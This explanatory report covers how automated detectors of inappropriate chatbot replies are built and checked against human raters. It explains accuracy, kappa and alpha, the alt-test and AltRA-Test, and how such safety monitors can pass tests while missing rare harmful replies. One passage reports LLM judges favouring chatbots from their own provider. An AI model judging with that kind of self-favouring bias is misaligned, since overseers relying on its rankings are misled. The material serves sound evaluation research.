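# Automated detection of inappropriate chatbot replies: agreement with human raters and the limits of a single accuracy figure

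## How a reply is flagged and how the flag is checked against people

Automated detection of inappropriate chatbot replies uses a computer program instead of human readers to decide which replies are unacceptable. An unacceptable reply may insult the user, give dangerous instructions or wrong medical advice, or make no sense as an answer to what the user wrote. In this report, a detector is any program that does this labelling. Researchers test a detector by running it on replies that people have already labelled and counting how often the two sets of labels match.

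Researchers use a program to flag replies because there are too many for people to read. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 replies from seven language models. Two people labelled 1,050 of them, and a language model labelled them all. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for chatbots in South Asian languages, took the same approach, with human annotators labelling a 5% sample of 3,000 replies. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), on healthcare chatbots, rules out purely human rating of tens of thousands of items because of the time and cost.

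Measurements of speed and cost come mostly from similar tasks. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in healthcare, cites an experiment in which a language model took 22 seconds to rate a clinical summary and physicians took around ten minutes. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a language model classified hospital notes for about 3 cents each. A research assistant took two and a half minutes per note, at a cost of 63 to 83 cents. At that pace, one person would need about 1,750 hours to classify the collection that Mishra and colleagues built. Reading chatbot replies may be faster or slower than reading hospital notes, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

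### Why the words of the reply are not enough

An interview chatbot asks a user about hobbies. The user types "dance", and the chatbot answers "I wish I could... but I have no feet:-)". This would be a decent joke if the user had asked the chatbot to dance, but the chatbot mistook a hobby for a request. The reply contains nothing offensive, so a list of forbidden words would not catch it. The example comes from Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Democratizing Chatbot Debugging*, who trained a detector on transcripts of such interviews.

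Early safety tools grew out of work on toxic online comments and checked one message at a time. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called DiaSafety to show what such tools miss. It holds about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply, and every unsafe reply in it looks harmless by itself. For example, "I think so" becomes unsafe when it answers a racist claim. Sun and colleagues gave the replies alone to two existing toxicity detectors, Perspective API and Detoxify, and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe replies a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the unsafe replies, the two tools scored 0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.48 for random guessing.

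When the researchers put the user's message in front of the reply, the scores rose to 0.58 and 0.57. They suspect that part of this gain came from toxic words in the messages, so the tools may not have related message to reply at all. A detector that Sun and colleagues trained on the pairs reached 0.85. The dataset makes the older tools look worse than they would in ordinary use, because its makers filtered out the openly offensive replies that those tools were good at catching. It still shows that a detector without the user's message cannot catch a whole class of failures.

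The user's message alone does not reliably indicate whether the reply is harmful. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely.

Whether a reply is appropriate also depends on where the chatbot is used. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that a description of violence may be acceptable in a journalist's draft but break the rules of a general-purpose chatbot. A detector therefore needs some statement of what the operator allows, as well as the message and the reply.

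### Three kinds of detector

The simplest kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled replies. People label thousands of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches most of the labels. The trained program then gives each new pair of message and reply a score. The developer picks a threshold, and the program flags every reply that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bad replies but also flags more good ones. Classifiers can be small. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with detectors of 7 to 27 billion. In the basic form of this design, only the labels define "inappropriate", so changing the definition requires new labels and retraining.

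A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and was trained on more than 1.19 million examples. It takes a single text containing the task, the safety policy, a list of harm categories, the dialogue so far and the required output format. It outputs a verdict and a category, such as violence or self-harm, and for replies it also outputs whether the chatbot refused the request.

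Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on the application. The operator can count it as unsafe, which the Qwen Team calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. When the team tested the largest version on users' prompts, switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.81 on one benchmark and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.76 on another. The guard model was the same in both modes, so the scores changed because of how closely each mode's definition of unsafe matched the one behind the benchmark's labels. Any test score depends partly on this match.

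An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) with written instructions to rate another model's reply. It needs no training for the task. Mishra and colleagues asked their judge only whether the reply complied with a malicious intent, but instructions can be much longer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions about their surgery. The judge received the question, the reply, the surgical procedure and excerpts from approved guidance. Its instructions laid out a decision tree in which it first decided whether the question was within the assistant's remit, and then checked whether the assistant answered correctly or, for a question outside the remit, properly declined. Physicians wrote 132 practice questions, compared the judge's labels with their own,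 and revised the instructions where the two differed. They froze the instructions before applying the judge to real patients' conversations.

Changing an LLM judge's instructions is often not enough to make it apply a new definition of "inappropriate". Alloula and colleagues tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they mostly kept to the definition of "unsafe" they had learned in training, even when the instructions gave a different one.

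Detectors of one kind are also used to train detectors of another. Mishra and colleagues used their judge's labels to train and test five smaller detectors, and the Qwen Team had earlier Qwen models vote on the labels for much of its training data. A detector trained this way also learns the judge's mistakes, and a test against the same judge's labels will count those mistakes as correct.

### Where the reference label comes from

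Testing a detector requires reference labels, which are the labels treated as correct. A reference label usually combines the judgments of several people, and there are two common ways to combine them.

One way to combine several raters' judgments into a single label is a majority vote. For most categories of DiaSafety, Sun and colleagues showed each item to three paid online workers and kept the label that at least two of them chose. With three people and two options, a vote never ties, and it is cheap. But the final label doesn't show whether the workers were unanimous or split two to one. Many of these votes were split, and agreement among the workers was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

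The other way to resolve disagreements between raters is discussion. Two physicians independently rated each of the Mayo Clinic replies, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and brought in a third physician when needed. Han and colleagues had two annotators settle their differences the same way. In *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer made the final decision. Discussion lets a rater point out a detail that the other overlooked, but it takes more work and replaces two independent opinions with one joint opinion.

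Checking a detector against one person's labels is risky because annotators can disagree. Mishra and colleagues report that, of the 1,050 replies both their annotators read, one marked 161 (15%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (10%). A detector that copied one annotator perfectly would appear to make dozens of errors when tested against the other.

### From four counts to every measure

Suppose a chatbot has produced 1,000 replies and the reference labels mark 200 of them as inappropriate. The prevalence, the share of replies that are inappropriate, is then 0.20. A detector labels the same 1,000 replies. It flags 80% of the inappropriate ones and leaves 95% of the acceptable ones alone. Every reply falls into one of four cells:

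| Reference label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate | 160 hits | 40 misses | 200 |
| Acceptable | 40 false flags | 760 correct passes | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are arithmetic on these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all replies on which detector and reference label agree | (160 + 760) / 1,000 | 0.92 |
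| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of inappropriate replies that the detector flags | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable replies that the detector leaves unflagged | 760 / 800 | 0.95 |
| Precision | Share of flagged replies that are inappropriate | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.80 × 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.80) | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.875 |
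| Youden's J | Recall plus specificity minus one | 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 | 0.75 |

Recall is the share of truly inappropriate replies that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged replies that are truly inappropriate. They are equal here only because the detector flags 200 replies, the same number as are truly inappropriate. Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common inappropriate replies are.

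Two useless detectors show what the combined measures do. A program that flags nothing is right about all 800 acceptable replies, so its accuracy is 0.80, but its recall is 0, its balanced accuracy is 0.5, and its J is 0, the value for a detector that carries no information. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of these would be a misleading 0.60. F1 is 0.33 because it uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller figure.

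Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Two raters who hand out labels blindly will still agree some of the time, and they will agree often if both call most replies acceptable. In the example the reference labels and the detector each call 20% of replies inappropriate and 80% acceptable. If they did so blindly, both would say "inappropriate" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the replies and both would say "acceptable" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.68. The observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.92. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest gain possible:

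κ = (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75

Kappa equals J here, again because the detector flags as many replies as are truly inappropriate, but in general the two differ. Calculating kappa doesn't require treating either rater as correct, so researchers can calculate it between two people as well as between a person and a detector, and compare the results.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example these are 0.08 and 0.32, so alpha is also 0.75. Alpha also works with any number of raters, with raters who each labelled only some of the replies, and with ordered scales such as "acceptable, borderline, inappropriate". In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) rate alpha and a many-rater version of kappa as the most flexible measures for unordered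 labels. Alpha's weakness, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it does not separate systematic bias from random error. A detector that is consistently too lenient can therefore get the same alpha as one that errs in both directions.

Readers comparing published figures need to check which class each one counts as positive, because the choice can change F1. Collaco and colleagues treat a correct reply as the positive case and report an F1 of 0.954. Their physicians rated 357 of 1,285 replies incorrect. The automated judge flagged 322 of these and missed 35, and it wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct replies. With incorrect replies as the positive class, recall is 0.90, precision is 0.87 and F1 is 0.88. Accuracy is 0.934 whichever class is positive.

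The way test replies are chosen can also distort the results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a judge built on GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of 200 replies, 100 that it had flagged as unsafe and 100 that it had passed as safe. People rated 99 of the flagged replies and 13 of the passed ones as unsafe, which gives a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88. This kind of sample measures precision properly, but it inflates recall if the judge flags fewer than half of all replies. Suppose the judge flags 100 of every 1,000 replies. If 13% of the other 900 are also unsafe, as in the sample, it catches 99 unsafe replies and misses 117, so its recall is 0.46. The true harm rate would then be about twice the reported one, although the paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates.

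### What the flags are for

Developers use detectors to find bad replies, to estimate how common they are, and to rank chatbots. A detector can work well for one of these uses and badly for another, so each use needs its own evidence that the detector works.

Finding bad replies depends on whether each individual flag is right. In the running example, a reviewer who reads only the 200 flagged replies instead of all 1,000 sees 160 of the 200 bad ones and misses the other 40. If the flag blocks a reply before the user sees it, 40 users lose an acceptable answer and 40 receive a bad one. A detector used this way should be judged by its recall and precision on replies like those the chatbot actually produces. Raising one tends to lower the other, especially when the target is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages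 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the search for unsafe conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An estimate of how common bad replies are can be accurate despite labeling errors, because misses and false flags offset each other. The detector in the example flags exactly 200 replies, the right total, although 80 of its labels are wrong. Similarly, the physicians at the Mayo Clinic marked 27.8% of the replies incorrect and the judge marked 28.9%, although their labels differed on 85 replies. But the errors may not balance for a different chatbot. If a better one gave 100 inappropriate replies in 1,000, the same detector would flag 80 of those and 45 of the 900 acceptable ones, giving an estimate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%. A trustworthy count requires knowing the two error rates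 separately, and a single agreement figure does not determine either of them.

Ranking chatbots means comparing these estimates. In the example, the true rates of the two chatbots differ by 10 percentage points, while the detector reports 20% and 12.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the detector has the same recall and specificity on both chatbots, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is 0.75 here. The order therefore stays the same as long as J is above zero. If the detector is more lenient towards one chatbot, the order can reverse.

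That condition can fail in practice. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges decide which of two replies was better in 4,000 comparisons that users had already voted on. The judges assessed preference, not inappropriateness, but the study measured agreement on single verdicts separately from agreement on rankings. Every judge agreed poorly with the users on single verdicts, with a median kappa of 0.22. The judges' rankings of nine chatbots ranged from close to the human ranking to barely related to it. Han and Kim measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of chatbot pairs in the same order as the human ranking minus the share in reverse order. Two judges reached 0.89, with 2 of 36 pairs reversed, while one reached 0.17, with 15 reversed. The median was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the threshold for a stable ranking.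 Three of the five judges favoured chatbots from their own provider more than the human voters did, and this kind of uneven leniency can change a ranking.

A detector with a low kappa can still rank chatbots well, because errors on single replies can average out over many comparisons. However, a high tau does not prove that the detector can tell similar chatbots apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, notes that a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems differ widely in quality. Developers usually face the harder case of choosing between two good versions of the same chatbot.

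## The case for replacing raters when a detector agrees with them as well as they agree with each other

People who label the same replies disagree with each other, so no detector can agree perfectly with all of them. One of Mishra and colleagues' two annotators marked 58 more of the 1,050 replies as harmful than the other did, so the two agreed on at most 94.5%. A detector that matches one of them 94% of the time may be as good a rater as the other person. Supporters of replacement think a detector should not have to meet a higher standard than this, because a developer who would have accepted labels from another competent person has no reason to refuse them from a program that does the job equally well.

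A single score against the majority label can't show whether a detector meets this standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no accepted threshold for deciding whether, for example, an F1 of 0.6 is sufficient. A human rater would also score below 1.0, by an amount that depends on the task. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, proposed an earlier version of the human-level standard. They recommend scoring a program against one rater at a time and averaging the results. They also define "rater equivalence", the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the program.

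Researchers already use this standard informally on chatbot replies. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people rating each reply. The LLM judge's kappa with these raters was within 0.05 of the raters' kappa with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar result from 80 examples and three raters. On final replies, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.82, compared with 0.78 between human raters.

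Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because a majority vote is less noisy than a single person's label, and so easier to agree with. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.72 between its LLM judges and the majority vote of five people, but only 0.56 among the five people, on 30 replies. Suppose that five people and a detector each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time, independently. Two of the people will agree on 68% of replies, while the detector will agree with the majority on about 77%, even though it is only as accurate as each person.

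Some researchers argue that LLMs can be better raters than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares three people with three LLMs on 392 conversations. All six used the same long written definition of harm, and the LLMs were unanimous more often in every category. The paper examines 91 cases where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of LLMs. In some, the people had flagged content that merely sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. This gives LLMs an advantage when the rules are long and change often. However, unanimity among LLMs is weaker evidence than unanimity among people, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

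### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues turned the human-level standard into a yes-or-no statistical test, the Alternative Annotator Test (alt-test). At least three people and the detector each label the same replies, usually 50 to 100 of them.

The researcher first leaves out one rater, say Ana. For each reply, the detector's score is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the detector, and Ana's score is the share who agreed with her label. Scoring both against the same raters avoids the unfair comparison with a majority vote.

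On each reply, the detector or Ana gets a point for having the higher score, and both get one if they tie. Dividing each total by the number of replies gives two proportions, which Calderon and colleagues write as ρᶠ for the detector and ρʰ for the human.

Next comes an allowance, ε, for the detector's lower cost. The detector beats Ana if the data show convincingly that

ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

so it can win while being slightly worse than she is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for online crowd workers. The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more and their labels are more reliable.

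To decide what counts as convincing, the researcher runs a paired t-test. For each reply, the difference d is Ana's point minus the detector's point, which is 1, 0 or −1. With n replies, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t gives a small p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the detector if the detector were worse than Ana by the full allowance.

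The researcher repeats this for each rater. Each added comparison is another chance of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With three raters and a 5% limit, the thresholds are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. The researcher then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and counts that comparison, and all those with smaller p-values, as wins.

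The winning rate, ω, is the share of raters the detector beats. The detector may replace the raters if ω is at least 0.5, so with three raters it must beat at least two.

### A worked example with three raters

Ana, Ben and Carla are crowd workers who each label 100 replies as inappropriate or acceptable, and a detector labels the same replies. When Carla is left out, she and the detector are each scored on how well their labels match Ana's and Ben's. With yes-or-no labels and three raters, most replies produce ties. Carla and the detector score the same if they chose the same label. They also tie if Ana and Ben disagree, because any label then matches exactly one of them. Their scores differ only on replies where Ana and Ben agree and either Carla or the detector, but not both, disagrees with them.

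Suppose the detector disagrees with all the others on 6 replies, Ana on 10, Ben on 6 and Carla on 1. With ε at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Rater left out | Detector scores higher | Rater scores higher | d̄ | t | p-value | Threshold | Detector wins? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10 | 6 | −0.04 | −3.50 | 0.0004 | 0.0091 | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −2.87 | 0.0025 | 0.0182 | Yes |
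| Carla | 1 | 6 | 0.05 | −1.91 | 0.029 | 0.0273 | No |

The detector beats two of the three raters, so ω is 0.67 and the detector passes. The comparison with Carla would be a win at the usual 0.05 level, but not after the correction.

This result depends on the allowance, ε. With ε at zero, the detector beats none of the raters, because even against Ana, the weakest, its lead of four replies could easily be luck (p = 0.16). A detector that is exactly as good as the raters will almost never pass without an allowance, since it would have to prove that it is better than they are. Calderon and colleagues also found that results on real data depended on ε. Every model failed on all but one of their datasets with ε below 0.05, and nearly every model passed nearly everywhere with ε above 0.3. They accept any value that a researcher can reasonably justify, so a reader needs to know ε to interpret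 a pass. Passing with no allowance is difficult but possible. *LEXam* (2025) reports that a group of LLMs grading law exams beat all three experts with ε at zero.

### How often the alt-test justified replacement

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The data ranged from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. With plain instructions, the models passed in 25 of 56 model-dataset pairings. At least one model passed on eight datasets, and adding four worked examples to the instructions raised that to nine. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations.

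The dataset closest to inappropriate replies is LGBTeen, in which experts answered ten questions about replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support. GPT-4o passed on the ten questions together, with a winning rate of 0.75. On whether the advice was safe, its winning rate was 0.25, and only two of the six models passed. Part of that drop may come from sample size, since each question had only 88 replies and smaller samples make passing harder. Even so, a developer who cares about unsafe advice should test that label separately rather than rely on a pass for reply quality in general.

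Many researchers now use the test on small samples. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, reports winning rates of 2/3 and 3/3 for its two judges, using three graduate students, 50 items per task and an ε of 0.15.

Whether a detector passes also depends on who the raters were. Careless raters are easy to beat, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit weak ones. They ask researchers to publish how well the raters agreed with each other, and to use a smaller ε and more replies when agreement is low. The test can't reveal a mistake that the raters and the detector share, because the other raters' labels are its only standard. Comparisons with clinicians, whose training gives their labels more authority, are a separate body of evidence.

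### AltRA-Test: replacing one rating in a panel

The alt-test needs a group of raters who label many of the same replies, which large labelling projects often lack. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts. With so few ratings per person, the separate t-tests had almost no power, and the winning rate was uninformative.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, solve this by ignoring who gave which rating. Their method, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human ratings per reply, from any raters. It resamples the replies with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each sampled reply, it picks three human ratings at random, then forms a second panel by replacing one of the three with the detector's label. It subtracts Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel from the alpha for the mixed panel. Repeating this several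 hundred times shows how much the difference varies by chance.

The alt-test's decision rule is a non-inferiority test, like those used in drug trials, with ε as its margin. The test starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least that margin, and the method passes only if the data rule this out. With too little data, the method therefore normally fails. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the two methods are equal, and a small study may find no evidence of a difference even if there is one.

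In AltRA-Test, the margin is 10% of the disagreement among the human raters. If their alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must be convincingly above 0.56. The detector passes if the mixed panel's alpha minus the human panel's alpha, plus the margin, is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. The detector can disagree with people by more than the 10% margin suggests, because it takes part in only two of the three pairs of ratings in a panel of three. If it flags about as many replies as people do, it can disagree with them up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other before the panel's disagreement rises by 10%.

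A detector that raises the panel's agreement easily passes a non-inferiority test. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses a rival test, which checks whether an LLM is statistically indistinguishable from a human rater. An LLM can fail that test for being too consistent if it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Non-inferiority is the more sensible criterion for a developer who wants one reliable label per reply, but it is less suitable when a researcher wants to preserve the differences between raters.

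Omar and colleagues checked AltRA-Test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answer and could make the detector more or less accurate than the raters. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the detectors that were better than the raters and about 1% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the better ones. At any rate of wrong passes below 5%, it passed more of the better detectors than the alt-test did.

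They then ran the test on 20 real datasets with 18 models. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%) with one standard style of instructions, and in 95 (47%) with the best instructions for each pairing. The task mattered more than the model. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on the severity of hate speech. One dataset of photographs came with known correct answers, so the test results could be compared with accuracy. Eight of the nine detectors at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that a pass can reflect real accuracy, although people agree far more when naming objects in photographs than when judging chatbot replies.

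The most relevant dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people labelled for safety. AltRA-Test and the alt-test are two ways to check whether a model meets a human-level standard. On these labels, four of eleven models passed AltRA-Test, while nine passed the alt-test with ε at 0.1. Without known correct answers, nobody can say which verdicts were right. Across nine datasets the two tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases, and neither was consistently stricter. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. Whether a detector meets the human-level standard can therefore depend on which of two reasonable tests is used.

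The human raters on DICES-350 also had low agreement, with an alpha of 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test. Below that level, raters agree too little to give a detector a common judgment to match. In the researchers' simulations, a detector that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

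Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items often suffice. Models that passed with 300 items typically passed with about 111. But the simulations behind the 88% figure used four labels, and a detector of inappropriate replies usually has two. With two labels, AltRA-Test passed only 82% of the better detectors at 200 items, and fewer at 100. A developer with yes-or-no labels should plan for more than 100 replies, even when inappropriate ones are common.

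### What a pass means when inappropriate replies are rare

If 2% of a chatbot's replies are inappropriate, a random sample of 100 replies contains two inappropriate ones on average. It contains none 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰) and at most one 40% of the time. Passing the agreement test on such a sample is mostly evidence that the detector can recognise acceptable replies, which is the easy part of the task.

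For the basic alt-test this objection is decisive, because a "detector" that never flags anything can pass. If three perfect raters all flag the same two replies out of 100, the detector ties with every rater on 98 replies and loses on two. The average difference is 0.02, well inside an allowance of 0.1, and t is about −5.7, so the detector counts as beating all three raters and has a winning rate of 1.0. By the same calculation it would pass with up to 5 inappropriate replies in the 100, or up to 13 with the allowance of 0.2 for experts. In Mishra and colleagues' collection 3.66% of replies were harmful, so this detector would usually pass there. It passes because the t-test counts each tie as evidence that the detector is no worse than a person.

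Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They note that a model that always gave the top score would pass on one of their datasets, in which people gave that score to 89% of the items. They correct for this by weighting each reply by the inverse of how common its label is, where the label is the one chosen by a majority of the remaining raters. If two replies in 100 are inappropriate, each of those two gets a weight of 50 and each acceptable reply a weight of about 1.02, so the two classes count equally. With these weights, the program that flags nothing scores 0.5 below the raters and fails.

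Weighting fixes the bias but can't create information. Calderon and colleagues also give a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted replies that would carry as much information:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective size of this sample is 200² / 5,102, or about 8. The recommended minimum for the t-test is 30 replies. At 2% prevalence, reaching an effective size of 30 takes about 380 random replies, of which only seven or eight would be inappropriate, and those would carry half the weight. If the sample has no inappropriate replies, every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect.

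A detector that gives every reply the same label is less likely to pass AltRA-Test, because Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. When the program that flags nothing replaces one of the same three perfect raters, the panel's alpha falls from 1 to about 0.49, and the program clearly fails. In the simulations, a detector that always chose the most common label passed in at most 32% of runs, and only when human agreement was close to zero.

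Omar and colleagues do not test the rare case directly, however. They simulate datasets with randomly drawn label frequencies and report averages over all the draws. With two labels, only about 4% of such datasets would have a label as rare as 2%. They prove that the test limits wrong passes by assuming that the number of items grows without limit and that the disagreement expected by chance stays above a fixed positive level. With two inappropriate replies in 100, about 13% of the resampled sets contain neither. If the raters flagged nothing else, alpha is undefined in those sets because its formula divides zero by zero. The recommendation of about 100 items therefore has no support at this prevalence.

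A researcher can answer the objection about the rare class by testing on an enriched sample, one that deliberately includes more inappropriate replies than chance would supply. At 2% prevalence, a random sample would need about 2,500 replies to include 50 inappropriate ones, and three people would have to read them all. With an enriched sample, the researcher can run the test separately on each class, and a detector that misses most inappropriate replies can't pass the test on that class. *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses this design for a different task, with separate alt-tests on 74 questions that rest on a true assumption and 72 that rest on a false one. The design works as long as the researcher doesn't use the detector itself to find the inappropriate replies, since that would leave out the ones it misses.

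Even with enrichment, a detector can pass the test and still make too many false flags in ordinary use, because the allowance is a share of the replies tested. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2 of 50 acceptable replies on which three raters made no mistakes. With ε at 0.1, it still beats all three. In ordinary use, 1,000 replies would include 980 acceptable ones, and the same 4% error rate would produce about 39 false flags. Even if the detector caught all 20 inappropriate replies, only a third of its flags would be correct, while the raters would have made no false flags. For a rare class, the allowance on acceptable replies has to be far smaller than the values Calderon and colleagues suggest, and testing with a smaller allowance requires many more acceptable replies.

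## The case for reporting errors class by class

A program that never flags anything can pass the basic alt-test when inappropriate replies are rare. It is also 98% accurate if 2% of replies are inappropriate. Supporters of class-by-class reporting therefore ask for separate figures for recall and specificity.

Accuracy mixes the two. As Powers (2015) points out in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, it is their average weighted by prevalence:

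accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is the share of inappropriate replies times recall, plus the share of appropriate replies times specificity. For the detector in the running example, this gives 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.92. At a prevalence of 2%, catching every inappropriate reply instead of none raises accuracy by only two percentage points. Powers found the same problem in programs that label parts of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and some systems labeled it a noun every time.

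Researchers have long known the limits of a single accuracy figure, but many still report one. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) cites a survey of 517 papers on data with unequal classes, 201 of which used accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* sums up an internal test of two detectors with one "multi-policy accuracy" figure each. The larger detector scored 46.3%. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for every policy in the task. The figure doesn't show how many of the wrong answers missed a violation and how many flagged acceptable content.

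### An interview chatbot study with 91% accuracy

Han and colleagues wanted to help designers without technical training find inappropriate replies in the transcripts of a chatbot's pilot run. Their own interview chatbot had mistaken the hobby "dance" for a request. They collected 5,342 conversations that chatbots on the Juji platform held with 2,155 people in 2021. The chatbots asked about hobbies, work, friendship and a challenge the person had faced. Two dialogue researchers labelled all 8,987 replies as inappropriate, neutral or appropriate. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.795, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

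The detector relies mainly on dialogue acts, which are labels for what an utterance does, such as answering a question, making a request or complaining. An expert read 100 conversations on each topic, and the researchers drew up 12 acts for users and 14 for chatbots. An existing classifier gave each user message one of 43 general tags, and hand-written rules converted that tag into one of the 12 acts. A mismatch between the user's act and the chatbot's, as in the "dance" conversation, suggests a bad reply.

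Han and colleagues used these acts, the words of the reply and its position in the conversation as inputs to a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the label. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, about 1,800 replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a neural language model with 123 million parameters. Training took 11.6 seconds for the forest and almost two hours for RoBERTa.

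The forest uses some information from later in the conversation, including the user's next message and everything both sides wrote afterwards. A complaint from the user suggests that the previous reply was bad, but it arrives too late to block that reply. The method therefore suits its purpose, debugging from transcripts, but can't protect users during a conversation.

The headline result was an accuracy of 91.0% for the forest and 90.6% for RoBERTa. The results for each class look different:

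| Class | Forest: precision | Forest: recall | Forest: F1 | RoBERTa: precision | RoBERTa: recall | RoBERTa: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate | 0.789 | 0.819 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.795 |
| Neutral | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.936 |
| Appropriate | 0.916 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.909 | 0.965 | 0.936 |

Both models do worst on inappropriate replies, the class they were built to find. The forest misses 18% of them, and 21% of the replies it flags are not inappropriate.

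The paper does not give the size of each class, but its results allow an estimate of the share of inappropriate replies. With three classes, accuracy is the average of the three recalls, weighted by class size. An accuracy of 0.910 would therefore require 17% of the replies to be inappropriate if all the others were neutral, and 33% if all the others were appropriate. Including the precision figures narrows the estimate to about 22% for both models, because they fix how many replies the detector put into each class, and those counts must add up to the whole test set.

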